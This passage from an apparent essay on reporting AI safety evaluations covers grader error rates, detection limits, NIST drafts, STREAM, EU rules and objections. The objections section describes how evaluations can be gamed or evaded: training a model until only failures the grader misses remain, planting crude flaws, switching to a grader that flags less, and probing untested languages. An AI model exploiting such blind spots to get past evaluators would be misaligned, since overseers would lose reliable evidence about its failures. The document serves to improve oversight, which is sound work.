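Kaur's template is the most demanding on this point. Evaluators complete its 22 fields for each category of harm and each model. Two of the fields are the rate at which the procedure makes a known flawed model misbehave and the rate at which it makes an acceptable model misbehave. Kaur considers the first rate insufficient without the second. But the template has no field for the number of control models, so a rate from 10 models looks the same as a rate from 100. It also has no field for the grader's errors on single answers, so an evaluator could fill in the whole template for system A without revealing that the grader misses 40% of harmful replies.

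Palia and colleagues' 13-part record covers more of the reasoning around a test, including who makes the decision, who accepts the remaining risk and when the result expires. Evaluators have to describe how they validated the grader, list its known scoring errors, and report the numerator, denominator, missing runs and intervals. They don't have to give a figure for sensitivity or test any controls. They could fill in the scoring errors field with "the judge sometimes misses indirect requests", but readers couldn't use that to correct the result.

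#### NIST's drafts

In January 2026, NIST published the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also treats internet access as an important setup choice, because a model can use it to look up the answers.

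According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation that add together, the randomness in a model's replies and the choice of test items, neither of which covers the grader's error. An interval built only from these two would be like the narrow, non-overlapping intervals for systems A and B, which made a difference look certain when the evidence didn't support it. The draft's separate practice on finding bugs in an evaluation could catch some grading faults.

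The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further, but mostly in a different direction. They ask evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults such as failed connections, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Repeated runs are useful because a company can keep an agent away from certain tasks if it fails on the same 30% every time, but not if it fails on a different 30% in each run. Reporting the worst outcomes is useful because an average gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database.

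None of this measures sensitivity. If a grader can't recognise a certain failure, it will miss that failure in all five runs, and the agent will look consistently sound. The researchers saw how much grading errors can matter when they compared agents' stated confidence with their results on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Wrong answer keys made some agents look overconfident when they had been right. On a subset of tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved. The researchers concluded that NIST should warn evaluators about faulty benchmarks. They didn't ask it to require error rates for graders, and their comment gives none for the language model they used to look for rule violations in agents' transcripts.

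In November 2026, NIST opened a second draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It covers studies of uplift, which is the help a model gives a user beyond what the person already knows. NIST is inviting comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order now requires US agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

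The minimum report also fits uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, with a few changes. Each person is a trial, and the detection limit is the smallest difference between the groups that the study would reliably detect. Suppose each group has 50 people and 10% of those without AI complete a dangerous laboratory task. The study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate to at least 32%. If AI doubled the rate to 20%, the study would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. Readers need the detection limit to recognise that a result of "no significant uplift" from such a study would be uninformative.

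#### STREAM and the EU's rules

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers how developers built and graded a test, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well people do on the same test, and how the developers interpreted the result. The comparison with people is particularly useful for dangerous capabilities, since a model that scores 60% is well below experts if they score 90% but well above them if they score 30%. Human scores don't show how often the grader errs, so a report still needs to give the grader's error rates.

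The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test whose grader misses 40% of failures would probably lack internal validity. But these terms are general, so each developer decides how to demonstrate validity, and two developers could report figures that readers can't compare.

EU law is more specific about social media. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated content removal, and to explain how they calculated them. Recall is another name for sensitivity, in this case the share of forbidden posts that the system removes.

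Agarwal and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this law that an AI reporting rule could easily repeat. The law doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that weren't overturned on appeal, then raise that figure by rejecting more appeals. It also doesn't require a target set in advance, so readers can't check the published figures against one. An AI developer could make the same mistakes by using the grader's own verdicts as the reference standard, or by choosing an acceptable failure rate after the test.

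#### What developers publish

Published AI evaluations fall well short of even the simplest of these proposals. In Kaur's review of nine disclosures, the only result with exact counts was probably in the Claude 2 model card. That card is from 2023, so the review is weak evidence about the newest system cards. But the 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* also lacks a detection rate for its audits.

A developer could measure the missing detection rates by running its own audit on the AuditBench models and some sound ones, and could report them in one line of its system card.

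### Objections

#### It costs too much

Measuring a grader's error rates takes experts' time, because they have to label answers. In the comparison of A and B, the evaluators needed 400 labelled answers for each system. To find 200 failures by labelling A's answers at random, they would have had to label nearly 6,000.

Kaur replies that laboratories already have the data for every field in the template. They do have the counts, the setup and the number of replies per prompt, so leaving those out is hard to excuse. Kaur's claim is less true of the detection rates, which require running the whole procedure on the control models.

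Evaluators can reduce the work by planting failures instead of searching for them, and by reading all the flags, which are usually few. Palia and colleagues also suggest making the report more detailed when the possible harm is more severe. For example, a company checking whether a chatbot formats dates correctly doesn't need 20 models with a planted flaw.

An evaluator who lacks the resources to measure sensitivity can, with almost no extra work, publish the break-even value, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. This value is how wrong an assumption would have to be for the conclusion to fail. The platform with 47,000 reversals broke its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes, and readers can judge how likely that is. An AI evaluator who sees no flags in 520 independent trials could write that the result supports a failure rate below 1% only if the grader catches at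 least 57% of failures. A reader who knows that some graders catch only 35% would see that the result may not support that rate.

#### The numbers will look more certain than they are

Readers could trust a corrected failure rate of 3.4% more than they should because it sounds more scientific than a raw pass rate of 97%. The corrected rate depends on labels that people may dispute and on planted flaws that may not resemble natural ones.

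Intervals cover sampling error but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of labels or flaws. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether each error rate is estimated from data or assumed, and give the sample and method for any estimate. They also warn that an average over several groups may not hold for a particular group. A report therefore shouldn't pair a sensitivity measured on English conversations with a pass rate for Hindi ones.

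It would also be better to publish the raw counts along with the corrected rate, so anyone can redo the correction if someone later finds mistakes in the labels.

Developers may also fill in the form without thinking. Palia and colleagues expect their own record to become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing it. They want each important entry to link to evidence that reviewers can inspect, and the report to preserve disagreements between reviewers. They say nobody has tested whether their record changes any decisions, and medicine's experience with the STARD checklist suggests keeping expectations modest. Still, counts are harder to fill in thoughtlessly than paragraphs, because a false count is a specific claim that someone can check.

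#### It helps people who want to beat the test

A report that lists what the evaluation couldn't have found can also help people hide or exploit flaws. A developer who knows that a grader often misses subtle failures can train a model until only subtle failures remain. An attacker who reads that nobody tested requests in a certain language will try that language first.

Public test items have a similar problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Max Fenkell, a Scale AI executive, says DualChem's developers held the data back because models overfit to widely distributed tests. NIST also has a programme to test models on data their developers never see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation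 Program*. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Evaluators can publish error rates while keeping the test items secret. Palia and colleagues suggest that public reports give the methods, versions, exclusions and combined results, while authorised reviewers see the sensitive material. The evaluators would explain what they withheld and how this limits outside scrutiny. For the untested language, the public version could say that the suite covers 21 of the 24 languages the product supports, and only the reviewers would see the names of the other three.

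If a test is secret, outsiders can't check it for faults. Experts had vetted both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but later audits still found serious faults in each. A secret test therefore needs a published audit in which someone who didn't write the items checks a random sample of them.

The more serious risk is that the organisation under test will game the evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform can stop their check from flagging it by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. An AI developer can similarly improve its published results by planting crude flaws that any audit would catch, or by switching to a grader that flags less. Publishing less information wouldn't prevent any of this. Agarwal and colleagues want outsiders to set the parameters in advance, and Kaur asks developers to register the categories, target rates and decision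 rules before the test. Somebody outside the developer's team should also choose which flaws to plant as controls.

#### Outsiders don't have enough access

An independent evaluator who can query a model but not retrain it can't plant a flaw in the model's weights, and so can't measure how often the evaluation would catch one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to company operations. Part of the answer is that this access has to include controls.

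The developer could train the flawed and sound versions and give them to the evaluator without saying which is which. A third party would hold the answer key until the evaluator had recorded a verdict on each one. The developer would learn how good the evaluation is, and the evaluator would never need the model's weights. The developer could still choose flaws that are easy to find, so the third party should specify the flaws.

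Evaluators who can't get such models can still fill in much of the report. They can measure a grader's errors from transcripts alone. They can also plant some faults through an agent's instructions, as Luong and Sanyal did with the wrong reporting threshold for a bank, although this doesn't imitate a flaw that a model learned in training. Any failures they confirm set a minimum for the failure rate, even if they don't know the sensitivity.

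The model's replies alone are also not enough to support some claims. Palia and colleagues note that checking what an agent actually did may require database records, permission rules and logs that only the developer or its customers hold. Privacy rules may prevent even the developer from keeping real users' conversations, and synthetic or anonymised replacements can lose the details that made the real cases difficult. An outside evaluator without the necessary access should make a narrower claim, such as "the agent said it refused the transfer in all 520 trials", and enter "not assessed" for whether any money moved.
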